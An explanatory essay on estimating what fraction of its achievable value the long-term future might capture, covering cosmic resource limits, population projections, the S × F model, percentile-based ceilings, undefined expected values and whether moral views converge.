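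Energy for the launches is a minor constraint. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Launching two fusion probes at every galaxy within reach would then use six hours of the Sun's output. If each probe's replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short by cosmic standards. The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task that can be performed. Seeds and bacteria show that small self-replicating machines are possible, but nobody has built one that could start an industry on an asteroid after a journey of billions of years.

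### What if dark energy changes?

These limits on travel depend on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that physicists think makes the universe's expansion accelerate. In the standard cosmological model, its density never changes. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, and *w* is exactly −1 if the density is constant.

Ord also considers other values of *w*. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies is reachable, so the conclusions stay roughly the same. If *w* is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms in a "Big Rip", and a civilisation may have much less time. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit to the number of galaxies a traveller could reach given enough time.

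In 2021, Ord wrote that the best estimates put *w* within about 10% of −1. In 2024 and 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration reported that its galaxy maps, combined with other observations, fitted a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery in physics. Even if the result is right, it doesn't settle the upper limit, because how far a civilisation could reach depends on how dark energy behaves in future. On Ord's figures, a civilisation travelling at a constant speed would take about 60 billion years to get to 90% of the galaxies it could ever reach. We can't tell from present measurements whether the weakening would continue for that long.

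An unlimited number of galaxies might not mean unlimited resources. Ord notes that most matter may have decayed before travellers arrived, and that an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), conclude that eternal life is implausible in any universe, although they allow that strong gravitational effects might get around their limits. If the upper limit were infinite, every finite future would capture 0% of the achievable value, so the fraction could not distinguish good finite futures from bad ones.

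### Energy and a colder universe

Bostrom's energy figure covers only starlight, a tiny part of what exists. Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at around 10⁷⁰ joules, a million times the 10⁶⁴ joules in the table, though 69% of it is dark energy. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, at least 57 times as much. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. The range of usable energy that physics allows is therefore very wide, and how much of it could be captured depends on engineering.

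The amount of computing that each joule can support is even less certain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least

**E = kT ln 2**

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 kelvin, so the minimum today is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, and one joule could erase about 4 × 10²² bits. Bostrom's 10²¹ operations per joule is about a fortieth of this limit if each operation erases one bit.

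The limit rises as the universe cools. Ord calculates that in about 1.4 trillion years the background temperature will reach a floor of 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, at which a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might store their energy until then. Multiplying Bostrom's total by 10³⁰ would give 10⁸⁸ lives. Ord treats such gains only as an upper bound, because there may be no hardware that works reliably at such temperatures.

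Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such advantage. In their view, the proposal wrongly assumes that a computer can release its waste entropy only into the background radiation. The universe contains vast stores of matter that are far from maximum disorder, and a civilisation could transfer the entropy to them, using up one bit of order for each bit it erases. It could do this however warm the background is. The objection removes the reason for waiting, but it doesn't show that 10⁸⁵ operations is the most physics allows.

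Bostrom presents 10⁸⁵ operations as a lower bound and expects the true number to be much larger, partly because reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could get around Landauer's minimum. A commenter on the reposted passage cites an upper bound of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations, which Krauss and Starkman derived from the acceleration of the universe. At 10²⁷ operations per life, Bostrom's number allows 10⁵⁸ lives and the higher one about 10⁹³. Someone who measured value by counting lives, and expected the future to contain 10⁵⁶ of them, would estimate that it captures 1% of the possible value with Bostrom's number as the ceiling and 10⁻³⁵% with the higher one. A lower bound is enough for Bostrom's argument that the stakes are enormous, but using it as the denominator makes the fraction too large.

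### Stopping closer to home

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reports the population estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use for biological humans who stay on Earth, in the solar system or in the Milky Way. Bostrom's totals extend the comparison to the whole reachable universe.

| Extent of settlement | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives |
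|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
| Reachable universe, without digital minds | 10²⁸ | 10⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| Reachable universe, with digital minds | 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |

A civilisation that filled Earth for a million years would achieve 100% of the first total, but only one part in 10¹³ of the second and one part in 10⁴⁴ of the last. These comparisons assume a linear view, in which value grows in proportion to the resources used well. On a bounded view, in which value approaches a maximum, the gaps could be small.

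Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of how many biological people could live in the Milky Way is higher than Bostrom's estimate for the entire reachable universe. Bostrom assumes that only one star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people on each for a billion years. Applied to the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, the same assumptions would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ lives. Greaves and MacAskill's total is four billion times higher because they assume that civilisation lasts 10,000 times as long, with 400,000 times as many people per century. These assumptions raise the estimate about as much as reaching all four billion galaxies instead of one. Bostrom thinks his biological estimate is far too low, since building rotating space habitats could add many orders of magnitude.

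Even the estimate for Earth depends heavily on how long people stay there. Greaves and MacAskill get 10¹⁴ lives by assuming people stay for a million years. Thorstad also quotes Bostrom's 10¹⁶, for a billion people over a billion years, and MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶, for 10 billion people over 500 million years.

### The population that could exist and the population that would

Thorstad objects that such figures estimate how many people a region could support, not how many would live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. The average number of children per woman has dropped from more than 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and most developed countries have been well below the replacement rate for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per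 woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Raising the rate to 1.8 still gives only about 30 billion.

Some reply that high-fertility groups will gradually make up more of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. Others expect technology to make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are reasonable grounds for doubting a recovery over the next few centuries, but they are weaker evidence about millions of years, and Thorstad himself invites readers to treat long-range projections with some scepticism.

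Thorstad also argues that population growth would matter even if people spread to the stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes 1,000 years to fill up before its people want to leave, and that the next star is five light years away. The frontier then advances at 0.5% of light speed, twenty times more slowly than in Tarsney's model, so the settled volume at any given date is 8,000 times smaller. Long-run extinction risk would reduce the expected population further.

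The objection is strong against multiplying a region's capacity by a small reduction in extinction risk to get the expected number of lives saved. It is weaker against using capacity as an upper limit, because the fraction captured is the number of people who would exist divided by the number who could. If 30 billion more people are born and Earth could have supported 10¹⁴, humanity will have filled 0.03% of the available places, partly because of low fertility.

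Thorstad mostly leaves digital minds out of this argument but notes that they could reverse it. A digital population designed to value expansion might come much closer to its maximum size than humans would. The assumption about minds could therefore affect the numerator as much as the denominator.

### Sharing the endowment with aliens

All these totals rest on the assumption that the reachable universe contains no other civilisations. Bostrom limited his 2003 estimate to one supercluster partly because we can be less sure that nobody else will have settled a larger region first. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation travelling at half the speed of light could have left any of more than 2.5 million galaxies two billion years ago and reached Earth by now. No visitors are apparent, which may mean that such civilisations are rare. But MacAskill and Trammell, in their Forethought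 essay, think there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did.

Their adjustment for aliens, which lowered a fraction from 10% to about 7.7% in the earlier example, uses the formula

**F = (f − fA/2) ÷ (f\* − fA/2)**

Here *f* is the expected value of the future before allowing for aliens, *f\** is the value of the best feasible future, and *A* is the share of humanity's resources that aliens would otherwise have used. In the earlier example, *f* = 0.1, *f\** = 1 and *A* = 0.5, so the deduction *fA*/2 is 0.025. The deduction is the same in the numerator and denominator because the aliens lose the same resources whether humanity uses them well or badly. If aliens would have used all of those resources (*A* = 1), the fraction falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%.

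The formula seems to leave out the resources that humanity loses to aliens. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations split contested resources evenly, so humanity should also lose half of them. When *A* = 0.5, humanity keeps only 75% of the resources it would have had alone. Its expected contribution is then 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.05, its best feasible contribution is 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725, and the fraction is 6.9%. When *A* = 1, the expected contribution is zero, which makes sense because aliens who would have used everything equally well would have produced the same total without humanity.

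In the example with *A* = 0.5, either version lowers the fraction by less than a third, whereas changing the assumptions about computing or digital minds can change the ceiling by many orders of magnitude.

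## What changes when the upper limit is a percentile of what might happen?

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future so that the evaluator sees no more than one chance in 10,000 of anything better. This upper limit excludes most of the futures that physics permits but nobody expects. In the earlier table of five futures, the 99.99th percentile is the star-faring civilisation, so the physical optimum no longer affects the upper limit, and the fraction is 3% instead of 0.03%.

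### From expected value to S × F

MacAskill and Trammell built their model to compare ways of improving the long-term future. They divide the expected value of an action between the years up to 2100 and everything afterwards. Longtermists think the second part determines which actions are best, so the model keeps only that part and splits it by whether civilisation survives this century:

**EV = P(survival) × EV(given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(given no survival)**

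At first, "survival" means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth exactly 0, so the second product is zero.

A civilisation that survives this century might still fail later. If nearly all value lies in the far future, one that fails early contributes almost nothing. Three factors remain: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of then surviving for something like a billion years, and the expected value if both happen. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the middle factor. Dividing every option's value by the same constant doesn't change their order, so they remove it:

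**EV′ ≈ S × F**

The missing factor does matter when estimating a percentage, such as the 8% from the earlier illustration of 80% for S and 10% for F. If a civilisation that survives this century has only an even chance of surviving the later ones, the future captures 4% of its achievable value, because the 8% assumes that later survival is certain.

The definition of survival also changes, because a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would probably not be worth exactly nothing. MacAskill and Trammell's Forethought essay therefore counts civilisation as failing to survive if something all but guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. In the illustration, these failures have a 20% chance and are worth at most 0.1% each, so counting their value would add at most 0.02 percentage points to the 8%.

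However, the width of this near-zero band depends on the ceiling. Suppose events this century determine which of the five futures in the earlier table comes about. With a ceiling of 1,000, only futures worth 1 or less count as failures, so S is 80%, F is 3.7%, and their product is the correct 3%. With the physical optimum as the ceiling, the band extends to 100 and includes both the patched-up present and the common-sense utopia, so a hundred billion happy people on a restored Earth would count as an existential catastrophe. S and F are then both 1%, and their product is 0.01%, a third of the correct 0.03%.

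Moorhouse's warning that a future with a tiny score can still be full of joy applies here too. His example in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* is worth 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible future, a hundredth of the value needed to leave the near-zero band. If it became permanent this century, it would be in the same category as extinction in the model.

### The estimates of S and F

MacAskill and Trammell give three pairs of values to show the range they find reasonable. Multiplying each pair gives the last column.

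| S | F | S × F |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |

F varies by a factor of 50 and S by only about 1.5, so almost all the uncertainty about their product comes from F. The two authors use such pairs mainly to compare priorities. With S at 80% and F at 10%, they rate non-flourishing as a problem 36 times the scale of existential catastrophe.

S covers all life that originates on Earth. A pandemic might kill every human but spare other species. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Trammell give nonhuman life a better than even chance of then developing a civilisation. So S is higher than the probability that humans survive.

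F is the expected value given survival, and worlds that survive may differ from worlds that don't. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%; if it is badly run, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are 10% and 20%, which match the illustrative values. But the expected value is 0.5 × 0.98 × 19% + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1%, or 9.6%, rather than the 8% obtained by multiplying average Flourishing by the average chance of survival. A world that survives is more likely to be a well-run one, so F is 12% rather than the simple average of 10%.

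MacAskill's estimate of F rose from under 1% to nearly 10%, then settled at 5% to 10%. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute the change to arguments about whether people will aim at the best futures or bargain their way to them. These arguments affect the numerator. But the older figure is described only as a share of what the future's value "might be", which need not mean the 99.99th percentile, so some of the rise could come from a change of denominator.

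### Beliefs and conduct in the denominator

People who agree about physics and value would get the same upper limit if it were based on physics, but they can get different limits from a percentile, because it depends on how likely each person thinks each outcome is. Suppose someone sees a 0.005% chance of a future worth 100, a 10% chance of a future worth 1, and otherwise expects 0. The expected value is 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105. The chance of anything better than 1 is below one in 10,000, so the 99.99th percentile is 1. The expected value is therefore 10.5% of the upper limit, but only about 0.1% of the best outcome.

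A second person agrees about all three values but puts the chance of the best future at 0.02%. This raises the expected value slightly, to 0.12, but it also raises the 99.99th percentile to 100, so the fraction is 0.12%. The second person is more hopeful than the first but reports a fraction almost 90 times smaller. It is hard to imagine evidence about the distant future that could distinguish a 0.005% chance from a 0.02% one.

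The percentile also depends on what people are likely to do. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns against inferring what is likely from what is possible. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but it doesn't follow that General Motors is unlikely to build one, because people can make a rare arrangement common if they want it. Similarly, a lack of interest can keep the chance of an easily achieved future below 0.01%, too low for it to set the upper limit. In the example, suppose the few people who would have built the best future lose interest, and its chance falls from 0.02% to 0.005%. The fraction then rises from 0.12% to 10.5%, even though technology and resources haven't changed.

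For the same reason, a percentile is a poor measure of wasted potential. If the gifted student in the earlier example will almost certainly never work, even the 99.99th percentile of her prospects is a life without achievement, and she can expect to reach close to 100% of that ceiling. A percentile ceiling is a useful measure of ambition only when someone is reasonably likely to be ambitious.

The distribution also combines doubts about conduct with doubts about physics. Estimates of how many lives the reachable universe could support range from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁹³. Suppose someone gives the higher number a 1% chance and the lower one 99%, takes the linear view of value, and is sure that civilisation will use every resource perfectly. The expected value is about 10⁹¹ lives and the 99.99th percentile is 10⁹³, so the expected value is 1% of the upper limit. No improvement in human conduct could raise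 that percentage. A low percentage can therefore mean that people will squander their resources, or only that they might have far fewer resources than in the best case.

One remedy would be to calculate the fraction separately for each hypothesis about physics and then average the results. In this example the average would be 100%, which describes the conduct correctly. But the averaged fraction is no longer the expected value divided by a single ceiling, and an action that raised the average might lower the expected number of lives.

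### How the shape of the distribution moves the fraction

For smooth distributions, the result depends on how quickly high values become improbable. In a uniform distribution, every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely. The mean is half the maximum, and any high percentile is close to the maximum, so the fraction stays near 50%.

In a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large fortunes, the chance of exceeding a value *v* is

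**P(V > v) = v^(−α), for v of at least 1**

where the exponent α controls the tail, meaning the part of the distribution with extreme values. With α = 1.5, a future 100 times as good is 1,000 times less likely. The mean is α ÷ (α − 1), which is 3. The 99.99th percentile is the value with a one-in-10,000 chance of something better, or 10,000^(1/1.5) ≈ 464, so the fraction is 3 ÷ 464, about 0.65%. With α = 3, large values are much rarer, the mean is 1.5, and the same percentile is only 21.5.

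| Distribution | Mean ÷ 99th percentile | Mean ÷ 99.9th percentile | Mean ÷ 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 14% | 3% | 0.65% |

The choice of percentile hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row each extra nine (moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile, for example) divides the fraction by 4.6. Someone who thinks value is heavy-tailed can therefore report 14% or 0.65%, depending on the percentile they choose, without changing any belief about the future.

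Real prospects are unlikely to follow any of these curves exactly. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a related distribution, that of how much value future people will get from each unit of resources. It can't be a plain Pareto distribution, because people can use resources to cause suffering, which has negative value. It probably also has a maximum, since a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. It should have extra probability at the very top, because some people will try to do as much good as they can, and a smaller bump at the bottom, because others will try to do harm.

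The bump at the top could matter more than the rest of the curve. Suppose ordinary futures are worth 1 and a future whose inhabitants aim at the best and achieve it is worth 1,000. If the second kind has a 1% chance, the expected value is about 11 and the fraction is 1.1%. If it has a 10% chance, the fraction is about 10%. The same holds if resources are divided in proportion, with a tenth going to the best use and the rest to ordinary ones. With numbers like these, the details of the tail below the bump barely affect F, so an F of 5% to 10% is roughly the share of the future that one expects to belong to people who both want the best outcome and know what it is.

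It is still unclear how heavy the tail is. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that the value of experiences has a heavy tail, at least if value consists of pleasure. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too, which would favour a light tail. Both could be true if experiences differ modestly within a type and enormously between types. For example, holding twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism, which seems right because all of this evidence comes from human brains, which did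 not evolve to feel as good as possible.

### Why the best possible future makes a bad denominator

Dividing by the value of the best possible future avoids the need to choose a percentile, but that value can change for reasons that shouldn't matter. Suppose people conclude that their world is 50% as good as the best that could have happened. They then discover that there had been one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of an outcome five times better than the supposed best. Their score drops from 50% to 10%, even though their world is no worse and the discovery adds practically nothing to the expected value of the prospects they once had.

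Ten per cent of the new maximum is exactly as much value as 50% of the old one, so a defender of the maximum can reply that the arithmetic is correct. But people will read 10% and 50% as very different assessments of the world, and when the maximum is the denominator, that difference can depend entirely on an event that was never going to happen.

The objection applies to some informal ways of speaking. In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described "viatopia" as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, meaning one "at least 90% as good as a future that we could have". If "could" covers everything possible, a society on track for 95 out of a possible 100 units of value would stop being a viatopia after a discovery like the one above, because it would then be on track for only 19% of the maximum. If the standard were the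 99.99th percentile, the discovery would not change whether the society was a viatopia.

Averaging the upper tail, for example by taking the mean value of the best 0.01% of the distribution, also keeps remote outcomes from dominating. An outcome with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is so small a part of that tail that it can be five times better than everything else and still make no visible difference. The average also avoids the sudden jump in the earlier three-outcome example. When the best future, worth 100, has a 0.005% chance, it fills half of the top 0.01%, and futures worth 1 fill the other half, so the ceiling is 50.5 and the fraction is 0.21%. Raising the chance to 0.02% brings the ceiling to 100 and the fraction to 0.12%. With the plain percentile, the same change took the fraction from 10.5% to 0.12%.

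The drawback of a tail average is that it depends on how extreme the extreme outcomes are. A one-in-a-trillion outcome would dominate the average if it were valuable enough, but would not affect the percentile however valuable it was. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the average above any cut-off is three times the cut-off, so using the tail average instead of the percentile lowers the fraction from 0.65% to 0.22%.

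Neither method explains where the cut-off should be, and the idea of a feasible future gives no reason to choose one chance in 10,000 over one in 1,000 or one in a million. MacAskill has used more than one standard. His essay with Trammell uses the 99.99th percentile for the value of whole futures, while *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he also co-wrote, uses the 99.9th for the efficiency of resource use. These are different quantities, so the two standards aren't inconsistent, but on the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution, moving from the 99.99th percentile to the 99.9th would divide the upper limit by 4.6. People who speak loosely of the best possible future are probably already ignoring remote outcomes without saying where they stop. A stated percentile at least lets a reader recalculate the figure.

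### When the expected value doesn't exist

Every probability distribution has percentiles, but some have no expected value. Wilkinson gives two reasons for suspecting that the future has none. The simpler one is that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game, described earlier, with moral value as the prize. If a prospect includes even a tiny probability of a game with no expected value, the prospect has no expected value either. Wilkinson doesn't rely much on this argument, because a person could reasonably claim to know that nobody will ever play such a game.

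His second argument starts from a date so distant that present evidence reveals nothing specific about what happens after it. If life survives until then, it may have spread into separate clusters. The expansion of space eventually carries these clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach another. Each cluster might die out, and each might found a new one. Wilkinson supposes that founding is at least as likely as dying, that value is proportional to the total number of years that all clusters last, and, for simplicity, that an average year is as likely to be bad as good. He replaces the complicated distribution that results with a simpler one that has the same important features, which he names the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value *v* is

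**p(v) = a ÷ (b + |v|^1.5)**

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Every outcome has a finite value. But at the high end, a total 100 times as large is only ten times less likely, so the larger the totals one includes, the more they add to the average. The good outcomes contribute an infinite amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, and the sum of the two is undefined.

Many details of this model are doubtful, and Wilkinson admits that it is speculative. Endless growth may be physically impossible, or a single event might be able to destroy every cluster at once. He replies that nobody knows whether either is true, and that his argument needs only a small probability that the model is right. If future lives are more likely to be good than bad, the distribution becomes lopsided, but both of its tails remain too heavy for it to have an average.

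A limit on total value would restore the average, and *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that current physics seems to allow only a finite number of arrangements of matter in the accessible universe. But this answers Wilkinson only if we are certain that some such limit exists, since being 99.999% sure still leaves room for the Aquila game. Even with certainty, the percentage might still not make sense. Suppose the chance of exceeding *v* is 1 ÷ √*v*, as heavy a tail as the good half of the Aquila game, and the distribution is cut off at a maximum of 10²⁰. The mean is then 10¹⁰, while the 99.99th percentile is about 10⁸. The future would capture 10,000% of its "achievable" value, because nearly all of the expected value lies above the 99.99th percentile.

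Without an expected value, ordinary decision theory can't compare any two actions, even when one saves a child's life and the other does nothing. One solution is to be sensitive to risk, so that ever larger gains and losses count for progressively less. Wilkinson looks for a solution that keeps risk neutrality. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory compares two prospects percentile by percentile and averages the differences. It correctly ranks saving the child above doing nothing, since every percentile improves by the same amount. But it can't compare two actions that give humanity different chances of surviving to play the Aquila game.

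Wilkinson's preferred remedy, Invariant Value Theory, cuts equal slices of probability from the top and bottom of the distribution, averages what is left, and repeats this with ever smaller slices. If the average approaches a finite limit, that limit is the value of the prospect. For the symmetrical Aquila game, the good and bad halves cancel at every step, so its value is 0. To compare asymmetrical games, Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the differences between two prospects. Under his theory, reducing extinction risk is the better option if the future leans towards good outcomes, but not if it leans towards bad ones.

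Wilkinson argues that trimming equal slices isn't arbitrary, because only equal slices give every symmetrical prospect the value at its centre. His theory violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third prospect shouldn't change which is better, but he argues that any theory that satisfies it must give up another very plausible condition. His theory also implies that, if the future leans towards good outcomes, even the slightest increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people alive now, which is harder to accept. He concedes that more complicated models of the future might defeat his theory too.

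Even where Wilkinson's theory succeeds, it rarely gives a finite value to divide by the ceiling. The symmetrical game does have one, and it gets 0% of any positive ceiling. When a game leans towards good outcomes, the trimmed average grows without limit as the slices shrink, so the theory can rank the options but can't say what fraction of the ceiling they capture. An evaluator who wanted a percentage could stop shrinking the slices at a fixed size. For the one-sided distribution above, without its maximum, dropping the top 0.01% and dividing by the 99.99th percentile gives a fraction of about 0.01%. Dropping the top 1% and dividing by the 99th percentile gives about 1%. In both cases the fraction roughly equals the size of the slice the evaluator chose to remove.

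## Whose idea of the best outcome sets the upper limit?

Someone must decide how much better some futures are than others before a percentile can identify a best feasible future. That decision requires a standard of value, and many authors base theirs on idealized reflection, meaning what people would favour after informed, unhurried thought.

An estimate can use reflection to define the best outcome, which sets the ceiling whether or not anyone ever reflects. It can also treat reflection as something people do and then act on, which affects the expected value. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill set the ceiling with an ideal standard of this kind but doubt that most people will reach it or follow it, which lowers the fraction of the ceiling they expect the future to capture.

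Suppose the best future by the ideal standard is worth 100, and a future in which people get what they want today is worth 3. If there is a 10% chance that people will reflect and act on the results, and they otherwise pursue what they want today, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 3, or 12.7% of the upper limit. The estimate would be 100% if it assumed that everyone would reflect, or if it used today's wants as the standard and expected people to satisfy them.

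### How the standard turns stars into value

A civilisation that filled the Milky Way but never left it would use about 10¹¹ stars out of the roughly 10²¹ it could have reached (both numbers are round and illustrative). Even if it used every star as well as possible, the fraction of the best possible value it achieved would depend on how value grows with the number of stars, *n*.

| View | Value of *n* stars | Fraction achieved with one star | Fraction achieved with the Milky Way |
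|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *n* | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Logarithmic | log(1 + *n*) | 1.4% | 52% |
| Bounded | 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*), with *k* = 10¹⁰ stars | 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.995% |

On the linear view, a civilisation that uses only the Milky Way's stars wastes practically all the value it could have captured. On the logarithmic view, each tenfold increase in stars adds about the same value, and the Milky Way accounts for 11 of the 21 tenfold increases, so the civilisation captures about half. On the bounded view, one galaxy is enough to satisfy almost every wish, and the other ten billion galaxies' worth of stars add almost no value.

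The estimate of reachable stars also matters much less on some views than on others. As it rises across the range given earlier, from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³, the Milky Way's linear score falls by a factor of 100,000, while its logarithmic score falls only from 61% to 48%. Its bounded score doesn't visibly change.

A percentage based on a logarithmic or bounded view depends on the scale at which returns start to diminish, so anyone who reports one needs to state that scale. The formula log(1 + *n*) sets it at a single star. If it were a billionth of a star's output, about twice the share of sunlight that falls on Earth, the Milky Way would score 67%. If it were ten billion stars, the score would be 9.5%. Under a bounded view with *k* = 10¹³, it would take hundreds of galaxies to come close to the maximum value, and the Milky Way would achieve only 1% of it.

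Someone unsure which view is right might give the linear and bounded views equal weight, average the two scores and get 50%. This treats the two ceilings as equally valuable. She could instead treat the first star as equally valuable on both views. The linear ceiling is then worth 10²¹ and the bounded one 10¹⁰, so the average value of the Milky Way is about 10⁻¹⁰ of the average ceiling. The two results differ by a factor of almost five billion, though she gives the views equal weight in both. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the importance of satisfying bounded views depends on this choice of scale, which they leave open here.

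Some people may have no such curve. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say most people today probably don't rank outcomes in a way that a numerical scale can represent. They also imagine someone who thinks things are about as good as they can get if her friends and family live well and the future isn't terrible. Her upper limit is low enough that a future could reach it without anyone aiming at the good. They leave people without a numerical scale out of their argument, so the convergence argument below concerns people whose standards are harder to satisfy.

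### What would have to converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They mean a motivation to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who helps the poor because she thinks it best has this motivation if she would switch on learning that something else was better, but not if she would carry on regardless.

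Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that convergence of this kind would produce a mostly-great future if nothing blocked it, but they think such convergence is unlikely. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought convergence likely enough that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future.

Much of what people already agree on is the value of things that help with almost any goal, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences do can both support a cure for malaria. But with much more power over the world, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would see little value in that.

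Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure can change sincere beliefs, but it doesn't necessarily move them towards the truth.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may still move further apart. Two people who leave the same spot will be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but they may not be after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as independent random walks on a plane, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time. In this model, views would on average be 100 times further apart after a million years than after a century.

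The model illustrates divergence well but is no evidence for it, because nothing in the model draws the walkers together. With a steady pull towards some point, however weak, the expected distance between them would eventually stop growing. The two sides disagree about whether reflection has such a pull.

Past moral progress may be a sign that people's values will converge on the right ones. Over the last few centuries, slavery has lost its defenders and democracy has gained so much prestige that most dictatorships pretend to be democratic. But people today learned their values from this same process, so they would probably approve of it wherever it had led. Moorhouse and MacAskill also list explanations for the change that wouldn't carry over to a very different economy. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised first happened to hold them, because they suited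 industrial societies, or because trade and the risk of war rewarded conformity. Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which they say they haven't vetted. It found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

Much past progress also relied on mistreated people speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if someone chooses to create them. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their designers could make them enjoy servitude and never complain.

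### Moral realism, antirealism and free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument asks what would happen if there were objective moral facts, and what would happen if there weren't.

If moral realism is true, some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks, so reflection has a correct view to converge on. But that view might strike most people as weird or even alien, and knowing it might not make them follow it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to avoiding a lecture about giving to charity. If it doesn't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, which they compare to accepting the lecture but not giving.

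If there are no objective moral facts, the gap between morality and motivation narrows, because what is good depends on what people want or would want. But people then have less reason to converge. On the simplest version of this view, a future is better if you prefer it, and the future can't converge on everyone's preferences because they already differ. More sophisticated versions appeal to what you would prefer after some idealizing process. People might still converge if one process were objectively correct, but anyone who doubts that there are objective moral facts should also doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. If the process instead depends on how each person would like to reflect, it can differ from person to person.

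Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choices that facts and consistency leave open "free parameters". Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise the total balance of pleasure over suffering, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. People with other moral views must also decide how to trade off different goods, and the exact shape of any diminishing returns. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give intuition compared with simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person is willing to move from her starting point.

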